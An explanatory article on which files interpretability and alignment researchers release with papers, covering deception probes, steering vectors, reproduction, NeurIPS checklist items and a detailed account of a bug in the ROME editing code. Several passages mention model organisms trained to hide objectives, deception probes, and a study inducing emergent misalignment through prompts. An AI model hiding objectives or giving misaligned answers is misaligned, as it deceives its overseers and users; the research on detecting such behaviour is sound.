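# Releasing Model Checkpoints, Probes and Editing Code with Interpretability and Alignment Papers

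## What researchers release with a paper, and why the paper alone is not enough

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and how to tell when they do not. Most papers in both fields now concern language models, and many report on something the researchers built for the study, such as a model they trained further, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numbers, or a script that rewrites part of the network. The paper seldom gives enough detail for someone else to rebuild it. Researchers therefore publish files with the paper, usually code and sometimes much more. How well others can check the result depends on which files are published.

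### The objects

A language model consists of code and weights, which are the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training or after a modification. Pythia, a family of models built for research, includes checkpoints from throughout training as well as the finished weights, so that researchers can see when a behaviour first appears.

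An adapter is a small set of weights that is added to a base model to produce the modified model. The usual kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose a weight matrix W in the base model has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096), and the modified model uses W + BA. The thin matrices hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Researchers who fine-tune a model to write in legal English can publish the adapter alone, but anyone who wants to use it also needs the exact base model.

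As a model processes text, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). In a model with activations of 4,096 numbers, the word "Paris" has one such vector at layer 20, and its values depend on the words before it. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on activations to detect a property such as deception. A linear deception probe for this model consists of a vector w of 4,096 numbers and a single number b. It takes an activation h and computes σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and a result near 1 marks the text as probably deceptive.

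A steering vector v is a direction added to a model's activations h to change its behaviour. The activations become h + αv, where α sets the strength. One way to find v is to average the activations over flattering answers and subtract the average over frank ones; a negative α should then make flattery rarer. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. It might turn 4,096 activation values into 65,000 features, with fifty non-zero at a given token. One of those features might be active only where the text is about bridges.

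A model edit is a change to the weights meant to alter one fact, behaviour or capability. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), for instance, can change a single matrix so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A model organism is a model that researchers train to show an undesired or unnatural behaviour so they can study it. For example, a model organism may have a hidden objective that teams of auditors then try to discover. Most of these files are hosted on a model hub, a website that stores and distributes them. The largest is Hugging Face, which hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).

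### Why the work needs weights

A person using a chat interface sends and receives only text. The activations stay on the provider's servers, so the user can't train a probe on them or add a steering vector to them. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) examine which kinds of research conclusions a closed model can support. A closed model can provide an existence proof, since one success shows that some system can do the task. They conclude that it can't support mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because they know of no closed model whose provider exposes its internal states. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download even if everything else about it is secret, is only sometimes enough, because studying how training produced a mechanism may also require the training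 data, the training code or intermediate checkpoints.

Closed models cause problems even for studies of behaviour. Providers update and retire them. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of two GPT-3.5 versions from 2023 that other researchers had compared and nobody can now run. A provider may also add a hidden system prompt and filters, and outsiders cannot separate their effects from the model's own behaviour.

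Kyle Miller, Mia Hoffmann and Rebecca Gelles of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counted the ways researchers use model weights. Their 2025 study, *The Use of Open Models in Research*, covers eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3. For each family, they took up to 100 of the most cited papers that mention it in the title or abstract, 557 in all, and kept the 258 that used a model in a way that requires its weights (242 after removing duplicates). The papers date from 2019 to 2024. Many fall into more than one category, so the shares below add up to more than 100%. The last column concerns the API, the programming interface through which a company sells access to a closed model.

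| Use | What the researchers do | Share of papers | Possible through a closed model's API? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapt a model to a task or domain | 67% | In part |
| Examination | Analyse weights, activations or architecture | 27% | In part |
| Compression | Cut the number or precision of the weights | 27% | No |
| Modification | Make other changes, including edits to stored knowledge | 16% | No |
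| Continued pretraining | Extend general knowledge with large datasets | 8% | No |
| Combination | Merge models or join text and image models | 8% | No |
| Hardware benchmarking | Run models on different devices | 1% | No |

Fine-tuning produces adapters and model organisms, and examination produces probes. Miller and colleagues list ROME and vector injection under modification. Papers often combine these categories. For example, researchers in Singapore examined the layers of Llama-2 and Mistral models, picked out several that seemed critical to safety, and edited those to make the models more resistant to malicious prompts.

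"In part" overstates what is possible for most of this work. As of June 2025, OpenAI's fine-tuning API accepted up to 512 megabytes of data, down from a gigabyte when the CSET study began. It let the user set a few training parameters and returned the loss on training and validation data and the accuracy on training tokens. The CSET team reviewed about 200 papers that mention GPT-4 or Claude 3 and found 129 that used them, all by prompting. Only a separate search found papers that had fine-tuned a closed model, eight in total.

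The team had discarded papers that only prompted an open model, so 67% is a share of the research that needs weights and does not measure how much research needs them. They also chose model families for popularity and benchmark scores, which, as they acknowledge, excludes models that researchers value for their open training data or intermediate checkpoints. Interpretability researchers have particular reason to choose such models, so the 27% for examination is probably too low for their field. The distinction between what an API permits and what it does not is more reliable, because it depends on the features of the interface and very little on the sample.

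A laboratory that has a model's weights may still be unable to run it. In a survey of 184 interpretability papers, *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) reports that 60.6% of work since February 2023 used small, weaker models, even though stronger open-weight ones were available. And even when the base model is open, as Llama-3 is, readers can't download a research group's fine-tuned version until the group uploads it.

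### Reproduction and replication

Reproduction means getting a paper's result again from its authors' own files, while replication means getting it again with newly made files, data or models. *Artifact Review and Badging*, a guide from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), and the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) define the terms in much the same way. Older computing papers may use the two words the other way round, because ACM swapped its definitions in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*).

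A paper might report that a linear probe trained on layer 20 of an open-weight model separates deceptive from honest answers with 93% accuracy. A second team can try to reproduce this by downloading the probe, the test answers and the scoring code and running them on the same base model. If they also get 93%, they have confirmed that the released files produce the reported result, but the probe may still not detect deception. If the deceptive answers in the data happened to be longer, the probe may be detecting length, and the reproduction would still give 93%.

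To replicate the result, the second team writes new answers of equal length, collects fresh activations and trains its own probe. Suppose the new probe reaches 61%. The original claim may be wrong, or the team may have read the activations at a different token or scaled them differently. The team can't tell which from the paper alone. With the original files, it can narrow down the cause by running the old probe on the new answers and the new probe on the old answers.

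Studies of machine learning in general suggest that a paper's text is often not enough to reproduce its results. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, report that one researcher, Raff, tried to reimplement 255 papers without consulting the authors' code and succeeded with 63.5%. His success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not answer, according to Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, who add that authors confident of their results may have been more willing to help. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, describe a smaller test in which an earlier team reproduced 6 of 7 papers that shared code and data, and 5 of 15 that shared only data. Their estimate that the reproducible share of AI research rose from 28% in 2014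 to 64% in 2024 is based on those 22 papers, which is a small sample.

Code can also differ from the paper it accompanies. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that some implementation details appear only in the code, and that authors sometimes omit from the public code processing steps that raised a score and that the paper barely mentions. When researchers release only the weights, readers can hardly tell which data and training procedure produced the model.

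### Reasons for releasing and for holding back

The most obvious reason to release code and models is to let others check the results. When the organisers of NeurIPS 2019, a leading machine-learning conference, surveyed their reviewers, they counted 2,255 answers from reviewers who had looked at submitted code and 3,881 from reviewers who wanted code that had not been provided. Releasing a model also lets other researchers test their own methods on it or build on it. NVIDIA researchers, for example, compressed a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model to 8 billion parameters and released the weights for others to build on. Release also makes comparisons fairer, because readers can rank two probes or two editing methods only if both ran on the same model and data. Researchers who release code may also get more credit. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with public code have, on average,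 more than twice as many citations as papers without. They stress that this is a correlation, and well-known groups may simply release more code and receive more citations.

One argument against releasing weights is the risk of misuse. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people who download weights can modify them, which makes the risks harder to manage. A more everyday obstacle is that authors lack time to tidy the code, or the person who wrote it has left. Hicsonmez and colleagues reject both excuses because results from untidy code may be untidy too.

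Researchers who build on a closed model may have no weights to release. A group that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, for example, can publish only its data, settings and outputs. Companies also hold files back to slow their competitors. The usual compromise is to publish the weights and the code for running them, often under a binding licence, but keep the training code private. Readers can then use the model, but they can't check any claim about the effect of training. When data is confidential, Pineau and colleagues suggest also reporting results on a public dataset.

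### From code to whole model suites

*How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, traces the sharing of model weights to AlexNet, an image classifier whose weights were public in 2012, and to the "Zoo" of downloadable models that the Caffe software project opened in 2014. Conferences, however, focused their policies on code. In 2019, NeurIPS began to expect, but not require, code with accepted papers that present a new algorithm. The share of accepted papers with code rose to 74.4%, from under 50% the year before.

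Coakley and colleagues used language models to assess 56,800 papers from five AI conferences and found that the share of empirical papers with open code grew from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. The share with both open code and open datasets grew from 11% to 64%. Their seven indicators cover code, data and descriptions of the experiment, but not weights, so a paper can satisfy all seven without releasing its central checkpoint.

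Model suites provide the most complete releases. Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, which Michaelov and colleagues count among the most open models, include training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints as well as the final weights. Researchers can use these to study when a mechanism formed and which data preceded it, which they can't determine from the final weights alone.

Ordinary papers, by contrast, have recently become less likely to come with public code. Hicsonmez and colleagues examined five machine-learning and computer-vision conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that the share of papers with public code fell at all of them in 2025. At CVPR and ICLR, the decline began in 2023. The share of papers with released weights also fell, though less sharply. The decline in public code is compatible with the decade of growth that Coakley and colleagues measured, since their data stop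 in 2024 and already show open code at ICLR staying flat from 2022 onwards.

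## Matching the released files to the paper's claims

Which files a paper should release depends on what it claims and how thoroughly readers should be able to check those claims. A reader can redraw a figure from a spreadsheet of saved scores, but needs the data, the code and a lot of computing time to check whether the researchers trained the model as they describe.

### Five levels of checking

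The easiest check is to redraw the figures and recompute the tables from saved outputs. For a deception probe, this requires the probe's score on every test answer, the correct labels and the analysis script. With these, a reader can find arithmetic errors, missing test items, or an accuracy that holds at only one threshold. Hicsonmez and colleagues want conferences to make this check part of peer review. They timed five experienced reviewers and found that a short evaluation script took about 5 minutes to check and a longer one 45 minutes to an hour. They concede that authors could forge the result files. Even genuine files don't show whether the scores came from the right layer or model.

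Training logs provide a little more evidence about whether the released files match the paper. If a paper describes three passes over 10,000 examples in batches of 10, training should take 3,000 steps. A log with 6,000 steps means that the researchers used more data or more passes than they reported.

The next level is to rerun the evaluation on the released checkpoint. Readers need the checkpoint (or the adapter and its base model), the test prompts, the prompt format, the sampling settings and the scoring code. They can then catch saved outputs that came from a different model and scores that depend on an unreported setting, and they can try their own prompts. But they can't see how the researchers arrived at the checkpoint. Hicsonmez and colleagues mention authors who keep the best of several training attempts, which may explain some results that nobody else can reproduce. Rerunning the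 evaluation on that best checkpoint would still confirm the reported score.

Reading the code is a weaker check than running it. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) evaluates interpretability research by executing its code. To isolate the failures that reading misses, it compares an evaluator that can run a project's repository with one that can only read the plan, code and report.

At the third level, readers refit the probe or redo the edit. Refitting requires the exact base model, the labelled training texts and the fitting code, while redoing an edit requires the edit request and its settings. Both take far less compute than training a model. Refitting is particularly useful because probes have so many adjustable numbers. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has activations of 8,192 numbers. A linear probe on them can perfectly separate up to 8,193 examples under any labelling,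 even a random one, provided no example is an exact weighted average of the others or otherwise redundant. Perfect accuracy on 2,000 training examples is therefore no evidence that the probe has found anything. Only accuracy on unseen examples counts, and a reader with the training texts can check that they were unseen. If copies of the test answers are among the training texts, and refitting without them lowers accuracy from 93% to 70%, the original probe had partly memorised the answers. But refitting can't reveal a flaw that runs through the whole dataset, such as the difference in answer length described earlier.

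Retraining from the recipe is much more work and requires the starting checkpoint, training data, code and all the settings. It can show that the described method does not produce the released model, or that the result appeared in one lucky run. The new weights will almost never match the old ones exactly, because training depends on random initial values, data order and small differences between machines, so readers should compare behaviour over several runs instead. If the retrained model behaves differently, they will also want the original checkpoint to see which model departs from the paper. Retraining reproduces any flaw in the recipe itself, such as mislabelled data.

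Finally, researchers can repeat the study on another model to see whether the finding is specific to the original one. This requires few of the original weights, but it requires the data, as well as code that works on more than one architecture. A failure is harder to interpret, since the original claim may still be true of the original model.

It can even be unclear what counts as the same finding. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which a mechanism in one model may correspond to a mechanism in another:

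- it has the same function
- it forms at a similar point in training
- it occupies a similar position in the network
- it interacts with other components in the same way
- it occupies a similar region of the space of weights or activations

He tested when and where certain attention heads appear during training. Attention heads are the components through which a model uses information from other tokens. For each head, he computed the average share of attention that a token gives to the token just before it. He did this for nine training runs of each of four Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 checkpoints per run. Heads that concentrate on the previous token appeared at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in every model size. Their positions varied much more than their timing. A script that always reads head 3 of layer 4 could therefore miss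 such a head in a second run of the same architecture.

### Which claim needs which files

The table below lists the minimum files a reader needs to test some typical claims. "Exact base model" means the model's name and revision, plus a copy of the weights if nobody else hosts them.

| Claim | Smallest sufficient set | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| "This probe detects deception" | Probe weights and bias; layer, token position, scaling and threshold; exact base model; labelled test texts; scoring code | The same probe gives different scores at another layer or with differently scaled activations |
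| "The model represents deception linearly at layer 20" | Labelled training and test texts; fitting code; exact base model | The claim is about the model, so readers must be able to fit probes of their own |
| "This vector makes flattery rarer" | Vector; layer and strength; exact base model; prompts; scored outputs with the vector, without it and with random vectors of equal length | A large enough push in almost any direction can change a model's answers |
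| "This edit changes only Y" | Edited weights, or their difference from the base; exact base model; tests for Y; tests of unrelated facts and skills | "Only" is a claim about everything except Y |
| "This model hides Z" | Checkpoint, or adapter and exact base model; prompt format; prompts that reveal Z and prompts that don't; evidence that the model has Z, such as its training data | An auditor's failure to find Z means little if Z may not be there |
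| "Training on this data causes Z" | The data and a control dataset; starting checkpoint; training code and settings; results from several runs | A single checkpoint can show that Z is present but not what caused it |
| "This mechanism forms at step N" | Checkpoints from before and after N; test texts; measuring code | The final weights hold no record of when a mechanism formed |
| "This closed model does X" | Prompts; sampling settings; access dates; raw outputs; scores and scoring instructions | The provider may change or retire the model |

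These sets are sufficient only for a fair test. To check whether a probe's training data contained copies of the test answers, a reader also needs the training texts, which the first row omits.

Two claims in one paper can require different releases. If a group reports that its model organism hides an objective and that a certain dataset produced the behaviour, the checkpoint is enough to test the first claim, but testing the second requires the training recipe and a control.

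### A release built around saved outputs

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent misalignment in both closed and open-weight models. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model that has learned narrow bad behaviour, such as giving reckless financial advice, also misbehaves on unrelated questions. The researchers induced it through the prompt, without any training. Each prompt contained eight harmful answers, presented either as examples of the assistant's replies or as documents to consult. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, presenting the harmful answers as examples rather than documents raised the share of misaligned answers to a broad set of questions by 30.0 percentage points when the harmful answers concerned finance, and by 31.6 points when they concerned extreme sports.

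Since providers can change closed models, Liu and colleagues treat the saved outputs as the record of what those models did. They log each run's access date, and an appendix maps the contents of the released package. It includes:

- all the answers and scores from the main experiment, and a manifest of the ten sets of harmful answers
- the question-selection code, the fixed prompt templates and hashes of the prompts (a hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the text does)
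- saved outputs from the earlier experiments, with hashes to establish where each file came from
- the human raters' labels and the rating instructions
- the statistical code, with tests on synthetic data
- a list of every result file

For the one open-weight model whose activations they analysed, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, they name the exact revision.

Other researchers can use the saved outputs to redraw figures and can also score them with their own judge, which they couldn't do if the package held only the percentages. Claude Opus 4.8 judged which answers were misaligned. Liu and colleagues gave the same outputs to GPT-5.5 and found the same ordering of conditions, and human raters who could not see the conditions largely agreed with Claude on a sample of 320. Researchers can also run the released scripts on a newer model, although that would be a replication.

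The map does not list the direction the team fitted in gpt-oss-20B's activations, so a reader may have to refit it from the named revision. The omission matters little here because steering along the direction changed behaviour no more clearly than steering along control directions, and the team makes no causal claim about it.

### How large the files are

File size is a poor reason to leave a probe out of a release. A linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 weights and one bias, which take up about 33 KB at 4 bytes per number.

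Adapters take more working out. For a weight matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, a LoRA adapter of rank r adds r(d_in + d_out) numbers. Each of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B has seven such matrices. Two of the attention matrices are 8,192 by 8,192 and the other two are 8,192 by 1,024, while the three feed-forward matrices connect 8,192 numbers with 28,672. Summing d_in + d_out over one layer gives

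2 × 16,384 + 2 × 9,216 + 3 × 36,864 = 161,792.

Multiplying this by 80 layers and a rank of 256, which is high for an adapter, gives 3.3 billion numbers, or 6.6 GB at 2 bytes each. The full model has 70.6 billion numbers and is 141 GB.

| File for Llama 3.3 70B | Numbers | Bytes per number | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 8,193 | 4 | 33 KB |
| Rank-one edit to one feed-forward matrix, stored as two vectors | 36,864 | 4 | 147 KB |
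| Activations at one layer, one token from each of 10,000 answers | 82 million | 2 | 164 MB |
| Sparse autoencoder with 65,000 features | 1.07 billion | 4 | 4.3 GB |
| Rank-256 adapter on all seven matrices in every layer | 3.3 billion | 2 | 6.6 GB |
| Activations at one layer, every token of 10,000 answers of 200 tokens | 16.4 billion | 2 | 33 GB |
| Full checkpoint | 70.6 billion | 2 | 141 GB |

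Ten model organisms would take up 1.4 terabytes as full checkpoints but only 66 GB as adapters. Researchers can usually leave out activations for every token, because they are large and readers can recompute them from the texts and the exact base model. One activation per answer is small enough to include, and it lets readers refit a probe without running a 70-billion-parameter model.

### What NeurIPS asks for

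Many interpretability and alignment researchers submit to NeurIPS, which requires a checklist with every paper. If the checklist is missing, organisers reject the paper without reviewing it, according to NeurIPS's *Paper Checklist Guidelines*. Two of the current checklist's sixteen items concern reproduction, and *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) prints both, along with the guidelines for each.

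Under item 4, on reproducibility, authors state whether the paper discloses everything a reader needs to reproduce the main results, as far as this affects the main claims. The item applies whether or not they release code, and according to the guidelines, reviewers will view a "no" answer unfavorably. Authors can satisfy it with, for example, detailed instructions, access to a hosted model or a released checkpoint. If the contribution is a new model, other researchers need a way to use or rebuild it. Access to a closed model may be limited, for instance to registered users.

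Item 5 covers open access to data and code. Authors who provide code should give the exact commands and software environment, and include scripts for the baselines as well as the new method. If the scripts cover only some experiments, the authors should list the ones they omit. Authors may answer "no" to this item, and reviewers cannot reject a paper simply because it lacks code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark. NeurIPS's *Code and Data Submission Guidelines* likewise only "strongly encourage" authors to submit code. Authors who send code for review must put it in an anonymous zip file of less than 100 MB, which is large enough for a probe but too small for the adapter above.

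Neither item makes a checkpoint compulsory. A team that trains a deceptive model and publishes the data and instructions can answer "yes" to both and keep the weights. (A separate item covers safeguards for releases with a high risk of misuse.)

Authors use this freedom in different ways. Xu and colleagues, who compare methods for training models on human preferences, answer "yes" on reproducibility and "no" on open access. They publish formulas, settings and a procedure for regenerating their preference data, but no code. A reader would have to write the training code and find the computing time, about 153 GPU-hours for the original project. Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026), in *To Align or Not To Align*, answer "yes" to both and link to a repository. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) also answers "yes" on open access, but promises its code changes and final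 checkpoints only "upon acceptance". *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) offers anonymous access during review and promises a public release before publication.

A "yes" may therefore mean either working code or a plan to release it. Hicsonmez and colleagues write that reviewers sometimes give credit for such promises, and that it is easy to find repositories that have said "code coming soon" for more than a year. They propose that a reviewer check that each link leads to actual software before the conference opens. NeurIPS is stricter in its evaluations and datasets track, which in 2026 required authors to submit any data and code in final form by the paper deadline.

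### How often authors release code and weights

The counts Hicsonmez and colleagues published for five conferences let readers compare code and weights. The percentages below are shares of the papers they examined. "Code" means training or test code.

| Conference | Code, 2024 | Code, 2025 | Weights, 2024 | Weights, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 46% | 44% | 29% | 26% |
| ICCV (2023 and 2025) | 48% | 41% | 30% | 25% |
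| ICLR | 53% | 53% | 22% | 23% |
| ICML | 44% | 44% | 16% | 16% |
| NeurIPS | 51% | 49% | 21% | 17% |

The decline in code that Hicsonmez and colleagues report for 2025 barely shows in their counts for ICLR and ICML. The fall at NeurIPS may be larger than it looks, because their count of 2,608 NeurIPS papers from 2025 with training or test code could be mistakenly high. It is far above the 1,927 with training code and the 2,079 with test code, whereas the three counts were close together in 2024.

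The gap between code and weights is much larger than any of these changes. Across the five conferences in 2025, about 47% of papers had code and 21% had weights. Some of the rest are theoretical papers with no model to release, so both shares are lower than they would be among experimental papers. However, a language model classified the papers, and the researchers believe it slightly overcounts releases, even after they adjusted its instructions until it agreed with a human on 100 papers.

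Other surveys report very different rates, partly because they look in different places. *Paper2Code* (2025) finds code for 19.5% of 2024 papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, less than half the figure above, because it counts only GitHub links in abstracts. *Towards an Understanding of Context Utilization in Code Intelligence* (2025) reviews 146 papers on AI for programming, of which 65 share code, 57 share data and only 15 share model weights. Rates can be even lower outside the machine-learning conferences. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) finds code for 12.2% of 3,967 articles on prediction models.

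None of these surveys reports a separate rate for interpretability or alignment papers. The conference averages may not represent them well, because readers can often assess a paper on a new training method without its weights but usually need the weights to assess a paper about a model organism.

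## Releasing model-editing code

A model-editing paper usually presents the edit as an equation, but readers also need the code to reproduce the results, because the code may differ from the equation. For example, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) can make a model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The public ROME code, released in 2022, computed a slightly different update from the one in the paper. Most edits still worked, but a few ruined the model, and two teams traced these failures to the code only in 2024.

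### How rank-one editing works

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced ROME to test a hypothesis about where GPT models store facts. Each layer of these models has a feed-forward block with two weight matrices. The paper treats the second matrix, W₀, as a memory that takes in a key, a vector representing a subject such as "Eiffel Tower", and outputs a value, a vector carrying the information the model retrieves about that subject. To change a fact, ROME alters the matrix so that the same key produces a new value.

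To compute the key, ROME runs text containing the subject through the model and records the input to W₀ at the subject's last token. This input also depends on the words before the subject, so ROME averages it over random prefixes. The averaged key k should then represent the subject in many contexts. Without the prefixes, ROME's overall score on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

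Next, an optimiser finds the value v by adjusting the block's output at the subject's last token until the model predicts the new answer, "Rome". A penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes the Eiffel Tower as a tower.

The last step is to insert the pair while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the keys already in memory and the columns of V their values. Meng and colleagues look for the matrix Ŵ that minimises ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk = v. They assume that W₀ already minimises the same error without the constraint. Solving with a Lagrange multiplier Λ gives

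(Ŵ − W₀)C₀ = Λkᵀ, where C₀ = KKᵀ.

The change to the matrix is therefore ΛkᵀC₀⁻¹, a column vector times a row vector, which is why the edit has rank one. The condition Ŵk = v determines Λ, and the full update is

Ŵ = W₀ + (v − W₀k) kᵀC₀⁻¹ / (kᵀC₀⁻¹k).

The residual, v − W₀k, is the difference between the new value and the current one. C₀ is the covariance matrix of the keys (without subtracting their mean), and its inverse turns the update away from directions that are common in ordinary text. Nobody can list every key in the memory, so Meng and colleagues estimated C₀ from 100,000 vectors recorded on Wikipedia articles. The denominator is a single number that scales the update so that k maps exactly to v.

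### What the released code computed

In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) investigated a failure that Gupta and others had seen when they made many edits to one model. Some single edits, which Gupta and colleagues call disabling edits, suddenly destroyed the model's other abilities and left it repeating one word. These edits involved unusually large updates, and nothing in ROME's mathematics explained their size, so the team compared the equation with the code.

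The code used two different keys. One was the averaged key k. The other, k°, came from the plain prompt with no prefix. The code computed

Ŵ = W₀ + (v − W₀k°) kᵀC₀⁻¹ / (kᵀC₀⁻¹k°).

The plain key appears in the residual and at the end of the denominator, and the averaged key everywhere else. The mismatch is easy to overlook because one script computes the row vector from the averaged key, another computes the column vector from the plain key, and each script looks reasonable by itself.

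Multiplying the edited matrix by k° shows why the edit still works on the plain prompt. The factor kᵀC₀⁻¹k° appears above and below the line and cancels:

Ŵk° = W₀k° + (v − W₀k°) = v.

The matrix returns exactly the intended value for the plain prompt, however small the denominator is. For any other key q, the output shifts by the residual times kᵀC₀⁻¹q / (kᵀC₀⁻¹k°). If k and k° are similar, this ratio is close to 1 for the averaged key and small for unrelated keys. If kᵀC₀⁻¹k° is close to zero, the ratio can be very large even for keys unrelated to the subject. The published equation avoids this because its denominator, kᵀC₀⁻¹k, contains the same key twice, so it is always positive and is small only if k is small in the norm that C₀⁻¹ defines.

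As a toy example with two-dimensional keys, let C₀ be the identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and k° = (0.01, 1), with both residuals of length 1. The published denominator is k·k = 1, which gives an update of norm 1, while the denominator in the code is k·k° = 0.01, which gives an update of norm 100. The output for an unrelated key such as (0.5, 0.5) shifts by 0.5 under the published equation and by 50 under the code.

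Gupta and colleagues tested two ways of making the keys consistent. Their r-ROME uses the averaged key throughout, as the paper intended, while p-ROME uses the plain key throughout. In the toy case, a complete edit would shift the output by 1 at both k and k°:

| Version | Norm of the update | Shift at k | Shift at k° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| r-ROME | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
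| p-ROME | about 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

Neither correction makes the edit work at both keys, because k and k° are almost perpendicular. Both do prevent the damage.

### Why single-edit scores hid the fault

Meng and colleagues evaluated ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. The overall score is the harmonic mean of three percentages: how often the edited model ranks the new answer above the original one on the original prompt, how often it does so on paraphrases, and how often it keeps the right answer for neighbouring subjects (such as the Louvre after an edit to the Eiffel Tower). Researchers usually make and score one edit at a time, restoring the original weights before the next.

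A disabling edit therefore counts as one bad case among thousands. For Llama-2-7B, 21 of CounterFact's 21,919 records led to such edits. Even if all 21 scored zero on one of the percentages, that percentage would fall by less than 0.1 points.

Gupta and colleagues ran all three versions on 5,000 CounterFact edits, first one at a time and then in sequence, keeping all earlier edits in place. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters.

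| Test | Original code | r-ROME | p-ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 5,000 single edits | 89.35 | 89.18 | 87.15 |
| GPT-J, 5,000 single edits | 89.32 | 92.22 | 91.42 |
| GPT-J, 5,000 sequential edits | 57.53 | 80.20 | 75.64 |

On GPT-2 XL, the faulty code scores slightly higher than the corrected code, so anyone checking the implementation by its single-edit score would have kept the faulty version. On GPT-J, the correction raises the score by 2.9 points, mostly through better results on neighbouring subjects and paraphrases. That is not much more than the 2.2-point difference between two runs of the original method, ROME, on the same model. Meng and colleagues reported the higher score, 91.5, though on a sample of 2,000 records, and Gupta and colleagues reported the lower one.

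The sequential test gives much stronger evidence. One disabling edit damages every edit before and after it. After 5,000 edits with the original code, the new answer was more probable than the old one on only 62% of the original prompts, compared with 98% for r-ROME. Gupta and colleagues also tested the models during the sequence on four general language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. Performance collapsed almost immediately with the original code but declined gradually with r-ROME.

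r-ROME, the corrected version of ROME, still performs worse as edits accumulate. Its score for neighbouring subjects was 80.6 after single edits but 59.5 after 5,000 sequential ones, and the updates kept growing. Meng and colleagues built ROME to change one fact at a time and did not intend it for editing at scale.

### An independent diagnosis

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same mismatch. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) had already shown that a single ROME edit could cause three different models to collapse. Yang and colleagues measured the numerator and denominator of the update for the edits known to cause collapse. The denominator averaged 0.04 for these edits and 9.60 for normal ones on GPT-2 XL, and 0.04 and 12.78 on GPT-J. The numerators differed by only about a factor of two on both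 models.

Yang and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, which is high when a model predicts ordinary text badly. The highest perplexity among the collapsed GPT-2 XL models was 26,085, compared with 69 for the unedited model. When they used the averaged key throughout, which is the same correction as r-ROME, the highest perplexity for those edits was 71.

Yang and colleagues also explained why editing some facts disables a model and editing others does not. On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject of almost every disabling edit was a single token at the start of the prompt. These models produce very different keys for the first token than for later ones. Adding a prefix moves the subject away from the first position, so k and k° end up far apart, as in the toy case. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B avoid this failure because their tokenisers, which split text into tokens, put a special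 marker before the first word. When the team removed the marker, those models collapsed too. In the 21 edits that disabled the unmodified Llama-2-7B, the subjects instead end in a full stop, which they did not explain.

The corrected code often fails to insert these difficult facts. On the original prompts, it succeeded for only 5% of them on GPT-2 XL and 31% on GPT-J, while success on normal edits typically exceeds 90%. The toy case illustrates the reason, since r-ROME shifts the output at k° by just 0.01. When Yang and colleagues added a random prefix to the test prompts as well, success rose to 100% on both models, but success on paraphrases was still only 17% and 33%. A reader who tests such an edit without the prefix might conclude that the release is broken, so the authors need to publish the test prompts exactly as they used them.

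### Whether the correction spread

Some later work adopted the correction. For instance, *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) tests its method on four editing methods, including ROME and r-ROME. But many researchers get ROME from a library and never compare its code with the paper.

EasyEdit, a Python library, offers many editing methods through one interface. In a 2024 GitHub issue, *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*, Akshat Gupta asked the maintainers to include the correction. They agreed, and his team submitted the code, although a conference deadline delayed adding it to the library. EasyEdit now lists ROME and r-ROME as separate methods, so users must know about the problem to choose r-ROME, the corrected version.

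The maintainers also announced in November 2024 that they had fixed "computational bugs" in ROME and MEMIT, a successor that makes many edits at once, and had updated the results in one of their papers. The announcement does not identify the bugs, so it is unclear from it whether plain ROME still mixes the keys. As of May 2025, the copy of ROME in EasyEdit's online demo had not changed since it was first uploaded, and its code takes one key from the plain prompt and averages the other.

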